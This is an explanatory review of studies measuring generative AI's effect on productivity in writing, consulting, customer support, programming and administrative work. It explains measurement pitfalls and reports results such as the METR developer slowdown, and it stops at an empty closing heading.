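# Generative AI and productivity in knowledge work: what studies have measured, and how little they cover administrative work

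## How the effect of AI on productivity is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a request. Since 2023, economists, software companies and governments have tried to measure how it affects the speed, quantity and quality of professional work. Most of their studies cover writing, consulting, customer support and programming. Far fewer cover administrative work, and companies that sell generative AI tools wrote many of those.

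Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, judgment or documents. Administrative work keeps an organisation running and within its rules. It includes IT administration, compliance (checking that the organisation obeys the law and its own policies), bookkeeping, payroll, procurement and casework. Most administrative work is also knowledge work, but researchers study it much less than other knowledge work.

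The tools are broadly either assistants, which answer or draft when a worker asks, or agents, which carry out several steps of a task themselves and give the worker a result or a proposal. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that examines an organisation's rules for who may sign in and looks for gaps. It can suggest a change or draft a new rule in a trial mode for an administrator to review and approve. A worker with an agent may do little except check its output, so a study that leaves out the checking will make the agent look better than it is.

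### Four outcomes that get mixed up

"Productivity" can mean the time a task takes, the output a worker produces per hour, the quality of that output, or the time workers believe they have saved. These measures can give very different results.

In an invented example, a caseworker at a benefits office needs 30 minutes to write a decision letter without AI, and 5 letters in 100 contain a mistake. When an AI assistant drafts the letters, her time drops to 18 minutes per letter. Her manager doesn't fully trust the drafts, so a colleague spends 6 minutes reading each one before it goes out. Mistakes still rise to 8 in 100. The caseworker guesses that the assistant saves her 20 minutes a letter.

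Her time per letter has fallen by 40%. Output per hour of staff time has risen by only 25%, from 2 letters to 2.5, because each letter now takes 24 minutes of work across the office. Quality has gone down. She estimates that the tool saves her 20 minutes per letter, but the measured saving is 12 minutes for her and 6 for the office as a whole. A vendor could honestly advertise the 40%, even if an auditor found that the tool had made the letters worse.

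Workers' own estimates are the cheapest of the four measures to collect, so surveys rely on them. A careful survey asks about hours and output separately. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked people how many hours they worked, excluding breaks, and how AI had changed the hours each task took. It then asked them to rate their present output if their output before AI was 100. Asking both questions distinguishes people who use AI to produce more from people who use it to work less. Both answers still depend on the worker's judgment, and in trials with software developers such judgments have proved wrong.

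A 40% cut in time per task is different from a 40% rise in output per hour. If the caseworker's letters needed no second reader, 18 minutes each would mean 3.33 letters an hour instead of 2, which is 67% more. When time per task falls by a share s, output per hour rises by s / (1 − s), so a cut of 0.4 gives 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Conversely, a rise in output of g corresponds to a cut in time of g / (1 + g), so 40% more output per hour means only 29% less time per task. The difference hardly matters for small effects, since 10% less time means 11% more output. It grows with the size of the effect, and halving the time doubles the output.

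The conversion also assumes that the worker spends the time saved on more of the same task. A caseworker with a backlog can do that, but a payroll clerk at a firm with 500 employees has only 500 payslips to produce each month, so saving time raises her output only if she has other useful work to do.

### Scoring quality

The quality of work is harder to measure than the time it takes. In most experiments, independent evaluators grade the finished work, according to *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). Some researchers now use a language model to grade it. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) had one check how many of a set of key facts each written answer contained. Counting facts ignores polish, whereas a looser grading scheme can reward AI-assisted answers for being long and fluent.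 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this risk among many others.

A lot of administrative work consists of sorting, such as deciding which invoices look wrong, which security alerts are real, and which accounts lack a required protection. Researchers often measure performance on sorting tasks with precision, recall, and a combination of the two. Suppose 10 out of 100 expense claims break the rules. A reviewer flags 12 claims, and 6 of those break the rules.

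- Precision is the share of flagged items that were right to flag: 6 / 12 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of the real cases that the reviewer caught: 6 / 10 = 0.60.
- The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that is 0.60 / 1.10, or about 0.55.

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and can distinguish between reviewers who get the same percentage of decisions right. This reviewer wrongly flagged 6 claims and missed 4, so she judged 90 of the 100 correctly. A colleague who flags nothing also judges 90 correctly, but his F1 is zero. The weakness of F1 is that it gives precision and recall equal weight, although in most offices a missed fraud and a needless query to an honest employee do very different amounts of harm.

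### Comparing speeds when one group is more accurate

People can usually make fewer mistakes by working more slowly. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, give the example of a psychological treatment after which people make fewer mistakes on a test but take longer. The treatment may have improved their mental abilities or only made them more careful. The same problem arises with AI tools. Workers may make fewer mistakes with a tool only because they take more time, or finish sooner only because they accept its drafts without reading them.

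Suppose a trial sets ten questions. The group without AI averages 5 correct answers in 40 minutes, and the group with AI averages 7 in 36 minutes. The raw time saving is 4 minutes, or 10%, but it doesn't account for the unaided group's lower accuracy. Some people in that group may have given up on the hard questions, which would make the group look quicker than it is. Bono and Xu, who paid bonuses for speed and accuracy combined, point out that skipping a question is rational for someone who doesn't expect to get it right in a reasonable time.

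Time saved at equal accuracy is the difference in time after adjusting for the fact that one group gave better answers. Bono and Xu calculate it in three steps:

1. Using only the unaided group, fit a straight line that relates time to score. Say it comes out as time = 10 + 6 × score, meaning that each further right answer goes with 6 more minutes.
2. Use the line to predict how long the unaided group would have needed to match the other group's score. For 7 right answers that is 10 + 42 = 52 minutes.
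3. Subtract the time the aided group really took: 52 − 36 = 16 minutes, a saving of 31%.

Researchers then redraw the unaided group at random many times and repeat the calculation to see how much the result varies. Two trials with IT administrators report time savings calculated in a similar way.

The adjustment tripled the saving in this example, but it may be unreliable. The line compares different people, so it may not show how much longer one person would take to get more answers right. If the people who know the subject are both quick and right, the line slopes downwards. For example, the line time = 50 − 2 × score also passes through the unaided group's averages of 5 right answers and 40 minutes, but it predicts 36 minutes for 7 right answers, which eliminates the saving. The prediction may also be for a higher score than the unaided group commonly achieved.

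For tasks with a single right answer, a simpler method, which Bono and colleagues use in part, is to compare times only among people who answered correctly. However, the people who succeed without AI are probably the more skilled ones, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups being compared are similar.

Some psychologists combine speed and accuracy by dividing the average time by the share of correct answers. When Liesefeld and colleagues simulated groups that differed only in how cautious they were, this ratio still made one group appear to perform better. They recommend putting speed and accuracy on a common scale and subtracting one from the other, which removed most of the false difference. That score is a better basis for ranking performance, but it isn't in minutes, the unit a manager will want when deciding whether to buy an AI tool.

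### Who gets the tool

All of these measures need something to compare against. A randomized trial assigns people by chance to work with or without the tool. If the two groups are large enough, this spreads skill, motivation and experience roughly evenly between them, so researchers can attribute later differences to the tool.

A laboratory trial is a randomized trial in which participants, often hired freelancers, do set tasks in an environment created for the study. Bono and Xu, for example, recruited freelancers online and had them work in real Microsoft administration software filled with simulated data for a small organisation. In such a trial, the researchers know the right answers in advance, everyone does the same tasks, and only the time spent on those tasks is measured. None of these conditions holds in a real office. Edelman (2024) calls field experiments the gold standard in *Selected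 Copilot Experiments*, a set of slides from the office of Microsoft's chief economist, but lists several obstacles. It is unclear how to measure whether an email is "better", or whether "faster" means less time in the program or less time in the window where the user writes. Reading employees' mail to find out also raises privacy problems.

A laboratory trial can show that a tool caused a difference on the tasks tested, but it shows little about what happens after a few months, when the novelty has worn off and colleagues depend on each other's work. It also doesn't show what people do with the time they save. Freelancers who take part in a trial don't have to use the configurations they produce, so they never deal with the problems a bad one causes later.

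A field experiment is also a randomized trial, but employees do their ordinary jobs instead of artificial tasks. Researchers have much less control in this setting, and many employees who receive a tool hardly use it. If half of them use it and those who do save 10% of their time, the average saving across everyone who received it is 5%. Both figures are valid, but a company buying licences for all its staff needs the 5% figure.

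The comparison group can also distort the measured effect. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of this type. One said that patients in a drug trial who aren't given the drug probably can't get it, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Workers with AI also pass tips and templates on to colleagues in the comparison group. Both problems usually make the measured effect too small, but it can be too large if people in the comparison group are disappointed at being left out and stop trying. The interviews suggest that the longer and more realistic a study is, the harder it is to keep the two groups apart.

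Some researchers don't stop the control group from using AI. Bono and Xu let both groups use web searches and other AI tools, so their trial measures what one product adds to the tools people already have. That is a sensible thing to measure, but the result is not comparable with one from a trial that banned AI for half the participants.

### When nobody assigned the tool by chance

An observational study compares users of a tool with non-users, without randomly assigning who gets it. It can draw on the records of thousands of workers or hundreds of companies doing real work, and it is often the only option once a product is on sale. Its main problem is selection into adoption, the bias that arises when those who choose a tool differ from those who do not. Early adopters tend to be more skilled or motivated. If they were already faster, a simple comparison overstates the software's effect.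 Selection can also occur within a single worker's day, if she uses the assistant for easy cases and handles the hard ones without it.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters. The invented figures below are for time to resolution, the time from when an incident or conflict is opened to when it is marked resolved. An incident might be a failed sign-in, and a conflict might be two contradictory device settings.

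| Average hours to resolution | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted the tool | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Companies that did not | 22 | 18 | −4 |

This method gives an estimated saving of 4 hours, because the adopters' time fell by 8 hours and the non-adopters' time fell by 4 without the tool. The adopters would have been expected to reach 16 hours without it, and they reached 12, which is 25% less. Comparing only the adopters before and after would put the saving at 8 hours, and comparing only the two groups afterwards would put it at 6.

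Comparing the change in each group removes any fixed difference between them, such as the adopters' head start of 2 hours. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which nobody can observe. Similar trends in the years before adoption make the assumption more believable. If a company buys an AI product in the same month that it hires three more technicians, the assumption fails, and the technicians' work is counted as part of the product's effect.

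Time to resolution includes nights, weekends and hours in a queue as well as the work itself, so it can halve without anyone working faster. A technician can also mark an incident as resolved without having fixed it.

### Every result has a date

A trial measures the effect of one version of one tool on particular people doing particular tasks. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) notes that the setting, the tool and the design of the experiment substantially change the measured effect. The tool may also change during a study, because providers update their models without telling the researchers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that four new frontier models came out while a single biology trial was running. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that testing a newer model means recruiting a new group of people and paying for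 the whole trial again.

In a typical 2023 study, most of the people using AI had only just started, and most of the comparison group had nothing similar. Since then, the models have improved and workers have become better at using them, which should raise the measured effect. But people in the comparison group now have AI in their search engines and office programs, which should shrink it. Older results therefore can't be assumed to be a lower bound on the effect today.

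## Writing, consulting and customer support

Three studies from 2023 did much to set expectations for generative AI at work. They covered professionals writing press releases and emails, management consultants planning a product launch, and support agents answering questions about business software. Between them, the studies used OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, which are far behind current models, so the figures are out of date. Some of the conclusions people drew from them have not held up well.

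### Press releases and delicate emails

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Each task was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. After the first task, a random half had to sign up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The other half had to sign up for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents, so that both groups had the same inconvenience.

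Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 in bonuses for quality. Three experienced people from the same occupations graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Some participants earned $1 per grade point, while others also got $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, which gave them more reason to take their time. ChatGPT saved about as much time under both schemes, so weak incentives for good work don't explain the saving.

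On the second task, the comparison group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and the quality of its texts was 18% higher. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and 10 to 20% of the comparison group did.

The evidence that ChatGPT improves quality is weaker when time is fixed. A fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. ChatGPT raised their grades somewhat less than the others', and the difference was not statistically significant in such a small group.

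Economists took particular interest in the finding that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. The correlation between writers' grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Writers with low first grades gained one or two points, while the grades of those who started high stayed the same. Both groups saved about 10 minutes.

ChatGPT mostly wrote for the weaker writers in Noy and Zhang's study, rather than teaching them or helping them write. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited the text, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. Longer editing didn't lead to higher grades, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. If strong and weak writers all hand in text from the same model, their grades will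 converge whether or not anyone's writing has improved. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this use of ChatGPT "passive pasting" and consider it closer to automation than to learning.

The tasks also suited ChatGPT unusually well because they needed no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and a short prompt could describe them completely. Noy and Zhang point this out and expect smaller gains in real jobs. Two weeks later, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the other participants. Users rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5 for their real work and 4.4 for the experimental task. About a third of the non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. That is a serious limitation for administrative writing, since good prose doesn't make up for a wrong amount in a benefits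 decision.

### Eighteen tasks that suited the model and one that did not

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit of generative AI depends on the task. They first released the results as a working paper in September 2023. The participants were 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They had an incentive to do well, because the firm told supervisors who the top 20% of performers were, and the bottom 5% lost a recognition that counts towards the annual bonus.

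All the consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on prompting. About half, 385 consultants, worked through up to 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe. The tasks included proposing at least ten ideas for an underserved market, dividing customers into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspirational memo to employees. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could produce good answers to these tasks from simple prompts.

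Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it (about 92% instead of 82%). They also worked 25.1% faster, measured by the time they took to reach the last question because nobody could leave early. Their answers scored about 32% higher, but this percentage depends heavily on who graded them. Business school students gave the unaided consultants an average of 4.4 out of 10, and AI added 1.3 to 1.5 points, or 30 to 34%. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, the unaided consultants averaged 7.1, and AI added 1.2 to 1.3 points, or 17 to 19%. The gain in points was almost the same, but the percentage was smaller because GPT-4 gave higher scores overall. Percentage gains in quality scores are therefore hard to compare across studies.

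The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just gave it the instructions and the files.

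| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time, minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Persuasiveness and coherence, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The abstract of the published paper describes consultants with AI as "19% less likely" to get the right answer, but the drop was 19 percentage points, as the main text states. The two AI groups together were correct about 65% of the time, compared with 84.5% for consultants without AI. They were therefore about 23% less likely to be correct, and their share of wrong answers was more than twice as high.

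The prompting materials didn't improve accuracy and may have reduced it. The group that received them was the fastest and the least accurate, although the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups was only borderline significant. The materials may have made people more confident in the tool, but the experiment can't show that.

The persuasiveness scores are more worrying for anyone who reviews other people's work. Graders who didn't know which recommendation was right scored each one on how clear, coherent and convincing it was. AI raised the scores of wrong answers as well as right ones. By a rough calculation from the published results, wrong answers written with AI would average around 7, while right answers from unaided consultants averaged 6. The exact numbers are uncertain because only about 20 unaided consultants got the case wrong. Still, a manager who judges a recommendation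 by how well it is argued could easily prefer the wrong one.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that people find equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. They designed the shoe tasks and the brand case to be about equally complex. The consultants were familiar with both kinds of work, but many didn't notice that GPT-4's output on the brand case was misleading.

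The most durable finding of this experiment is that AI's benefit depends on how well it fits the task. The researchers chose 18 tasks because GPT-4 was good at them and one because GPT-4 was bad at it, so a firm can't use either the 25% or the 19 points to estimate the average effect on ordinary consulting work. Models have also improved since 2023, and a newer one may well solve the brand case.

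### Support agents at a software company

Both of those experiments lasted hours, whereas *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents in their ordinary jobs over many months. The agents worked for a large American company that sells business software, or for its subcontractors, and most were in the Philippines. They answered technical questions from small business owners by chat, and a typical chat took 40 minutes.

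The assistant read each chat as it happened, suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. The agent could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3 that its vendor had trained further on the company's own support conversations. The training data recorded whether each conversation had solved the problem and whether the agent was a top performer. So unlike ChatGPT in Noy and Zhang's experiment, this tool had been trained on a lot of information about the company and its products.

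Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had the tool with agents in similar jobs who didn't have it yet, because agents got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first needed a three-hour training session, which only two people at the vendor could teach, and managers spread out each team's sessions so that customers wouldn't face long queues. The budget covered a limited number of licences, so many agents never got the tool. On an average team, 5% of agents had it in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021.

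The researchers mainly measured how many customer issues an agent resolved per hour. Agents who never got the tool averaged 1.7, while those who got it averaged 2.0 beforehand and 2.5 afterwards. The tool doesn't account for all of the 47% gap between 1.7 and 2.5, because the agents who got it were already resolving more issues and agents also improve with experience. Using difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.3 issues per hour, or 15%.

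Managers chose who got the tool and when, so this is an observational study, and its 15% estimate is less certain than the result of a good randomized trial. An earlier randomized pilot included about 50 agents, but the researchers did not know who was in its control group. They also repeated the analysis using when the tool reached an agent's company, office and team instead of when it reached that agent. This gave a gain of 0.55 issues per hour, nearly twice the main estimate. The finding that the tool raised productivity seems secure, but the size of the gain is less certain.

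The most widely circulated figures are slightly out of date. They come from the 2023 draft, which reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novice and lower-skilled agents. In the final version, less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, and the least skilled fifth gained 36%. Agents with two months of experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months of experience who didn't use it.

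The most skilled agents showed no significant gain in issues resolved per hour. They resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. This may become a problem for the tool because the vendor trains it on the conversations of top agents, who followed more of its recommendations over time and so wrote fewer of their replies themselves.

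The assistant's usefulness also depended on the task, and it helped most with moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle common ones, and the assistant often suggested nothing for very rare ones because it had too few past conversations to learn from.

Brynjolfsson called the early results "huge numbers" in *Generative AI Can Boost Productivity Without Replacing Workers* (Savchuk, 2023), an article from Stanford's business school. He said that companies introducing new information technology are often happy with a gain of 1 or 2%. The article also reported that customers were happier, based on surveys. In the later manuscript, the raw survey scores of agents with and without the tool don't differ noticeably, although customers wrote more politely to agents who had it.

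### What outages showed about learning

A worker who gets faster with an AI assistant may have learned from it or may only be relying on it. The support company's records offer a rare way to distinguish the two, because the assistant sometimes broke down. One morning in September 2020, an engineer's test crashed it, and almost every chat went without suggestions.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during the tool's large outages with chats from before the agents had it. The chats during outages were 15 to 25% shorter. Agents who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster during an outage than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were. The improvement was also larger among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. This fits the idea that agents had learned from the suggestions.

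However, when the tool was working, chats were only 10 to 15% shorter than before. If the estimates are right, agents were faster when the assistant was down than when it was working, which is hard to believe. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats that came in during them may have been easier. The researchers also knew how long each chat lasted but not whether it solved the problem. The outages are decent evidence that the agents hadn't become helpless without the tool, but weaker evidence of how much they had learned.

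Later experiments suggest that how people use AI affects what they learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. They then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Those who had used AI did better on both tests, but by less on the second. The advantage lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. Students who choose to be tutored may already be keener to learn, so this difference is weaker evidence than the overall result.

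Professionals may differ in the same way. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafts. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers interpreted this to mean that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

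### Does AI help the weakest most?

All three early studies seemed to show that AI helps the weakest workers most, but some support this better than others. Grades have a maximum, so a writer who already earns a 6 out of 7 can't improve by two points. Workers who do badly on one task also tend to do better on the next, because some of them were unlucky the first time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants in the bottom half on the first task gained most from GPT-4, though the top half gained as well. But they compare each half's first score without AI to its later score with AI, so part of the bottom half's larger gain might have happened without AI.

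Noy and Zhang account for luck by comparing weak writers who had ChatGPT with weak writers who didn't. The study of support agents provides the strongest evidence, because an agent's hourly output has no fixed maximum and the researchers found no strong sign that weaker agents were simply recovering from a bad month. So weaker workers do gain more in at least some jobs.

Less experienced or weaker workers don't always benefit most from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues (2024) in which small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya received business advice from AI. The stronger entrepreneurs benefited and the weaker ones tended to do worse, with no overall effect. In advertising, according to Yao's review, Chen and Chan (2024) found that experts produced worse ads when AI wrote the draft, while non-experts produced better ads when AI commented on a draft of their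 own. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that some studies find the largest gains among less experienced workers and others among more experienced ones. The effect of experience is also inconsistent among programmers and accountants.

How much the worker has to contribute seems to explain much of the disagreement. When AI can produce a good press release by itself, a weak writer can submit it and get a good grade, so AI helps anyone who would have written a worse one. But a shopkeeper given AI-generated business ideas still has to work out which of them suit her shop, and someone with poor business judgment may pick a bad one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a similar split across the literature, with novices tending to gain more on simple tasks and mixed results for complex ones. They count a task as complex if it scores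 high on at least three of four criteria: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context the worker needs.

Workers also differ in how much they use the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that the weakest fifth of agents followed 39% of the AI's suggestions and the strongest fifth 18%. Strong workers could therefore gain little because AI can't help them much, or just because they mostly ignore it. At the American software company, agents of all skill levels followed suggestions at similar rates, so differences in use can't explain why the weakest gained most there.

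Studies may also need to measure skill at using AI instead of skill at the job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, argue that skill at using AI is what matters, and define it as the ability to write clear prompts, check the answers and refine them over several rounds. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day over three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The rest could use textbooks, videos, other people and anything else except language models.

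The students took exams before and after. Those with ChatGPT improved more on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at using AI predicted who would gain, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Highly skilled AI users gained far more than average, while those with little skill gained almost nothing or did worse. Giving novices a list of topics and a suggested order made the results less uneven. If this holds at work, access to AI could create a new gap between colleagues, based on their skill at using it, while closing an old one.

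This trial's results warrant caution. The students rated their own skill at using AI in a survey, and the researchers didn't assign it at random, so students with high ratings may have differed in other ways. The students were also studying language models. Someone who uses ChatGPT a lot is likely to know something about how it works and to be curious about it, which would help with learning this subject in particular. A trial on tax law or procurement rules would be a much better test. The exams also measured what students had learned rather than how much work they could get done with AI.

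The claim that AI helps the weakest workers most is accurate for short tasks that AI can do well with little help, and for at least one large support centre, but it is not a reliable prediction about office work in general.

### Better models, but not always better work

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the typical productivity gain at 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments. The support agents' 15% gain is at the bottom of the field range, but it isn't unusually low for a real workplace. More than 70% of the experiments in the review used simple, well-defined tasks, where AI was most likely to do well.

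The gains in quality may not have grown as the models improved. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks with models of different generations. When the models worked alone, the quality of their output rose with the computing power used to train them, but when people worked with the models, quality stayed about the same across generations. The paper's explanation is that people stop once a draft seems good enough, so they don't get the best out of a stronger model.

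Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that people did not measurably improve ChatGPT's drafts. Careless editing can do more damage when a stronger model wrote the draft. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A company that buys a newer model may therefore see little improvement in its documents unless it also changes what its employees do with the drafts.

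## Software development

Programming is one of the most studied kinds of knowledge work, partly because programmers leave detailed records. Most teams keep their code in a shared store called a repository, often on the website GitHub. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main code. The team periodically packages the code as a release, a numbered version for people to use. Each step is recorded with a date, so researchers can count output without asking programmers how productive they feel.

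Estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity still vary widely. Programmers using AI took 56% less time in one trial and 19% more in another. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured and where the programmers worked.

### A small web server and a week's work

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked each of 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Everyone got a skeleton of code and 12 automatic tests that the finished program had to pass. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, could use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

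Among programmers who finished the task, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, or 126% more output per hour. The 95% confidence interval for the time reduction is wide, from 21% to 89%, because only 35 people in each group finished. The task had no existing code to understand and no colleagues to satisfy, and the researchers didn't study the quality of the code. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

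A later trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), also used a set task and found that developers with AI were about 21% faster.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their ordinary jobs rather than set tasks. They analysed three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt Copilot. At Microsoft and Accenture, a random group got access months before the rest. At the manufacturer, everyone got access within weeks, in random order.

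Across three companies, including Microsoft, developers who used Copilot completed an estimated 26% more pull requests per week. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, the average developer completed less than one pull request a week, and most weeks had none, so a real effect is hard to distinguish from chance. Only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and 30 to 40% across the three companies never tried it. The researchers therefore compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who hadn't, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on actual users. The average gain across everyone offered the tool was below 26%.

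The two studies measured different things, so their results do not show that Copilot's benefit halved outside the laboratory. Peng and colleagues timed one fixed coding task. Cui and colleagues counted weekly output in a job that also involves meetings, planning and reading other people's code. If writing code took 37% of the time behind each pull request, cutting that part by 55.8% would remove 21% of the total time and allow 26% more pull requests. The 37% is an assumption, but the example shows that both results could be right about the same tool.

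At Microsoft, recent hires and junior developers completed significantly more work with Copilot, but longer-serving and senior developers did not.

### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

The amount of work in a pull request varies. AI may lead developers to split the same job into more pull requests, or to write longer code that does nothing extra. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial designed to avoid this problem while still using real work.

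Researchers recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. They paid the developers $150 an hour, and the developers completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

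Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

People can also underestimate the benefit. Participants in Peng and colleagues' trial estimated, on average, that Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity by 35%, far below the measured gain. The average was the same for programmers who had just used Copilot and those who had only watched a one-minute video about it. In both trials, people who had used the tool gave similar estimates to people who were only guessing. Surveys of how much time workers think AI saves them may therefore be measuring what they expect of AI.

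Screen recordings from the METR trial show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Developers also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. These explanations are plausible, but a trial with 16 people can't reliably separate their effects.

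The developers reported their own times, and more than half had never used Cursor before, although those who had were slowed by a similar amount. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that future models might speed up these same developers. The slowdown became one of the best-known results in the field, but people often cite it without those warnings, and the tools tested are now far out of date.

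### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that edit files and run tests themselves. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 but warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
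| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a saving, but neither rules out zero. The bigger problem was the design, which required developers to do half their tasks without AI. Many were no longer willing to do so. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

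AI probably saves the most time for these missing tasks and people, so METR thinks the true saving was larger than the measured one. Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on something else while it runs cannot easily say how long the first task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent analysis of the data, tried to account for the missing data. Under deliberately generous assumptions, the overall speedup rose from about 6% to about 20%. The higher figure indicates how much selection could matter, but it isn't a measurement. Researchers may be unable to run a clean trial of a tool once workers depend on it.

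### What the studies add up to

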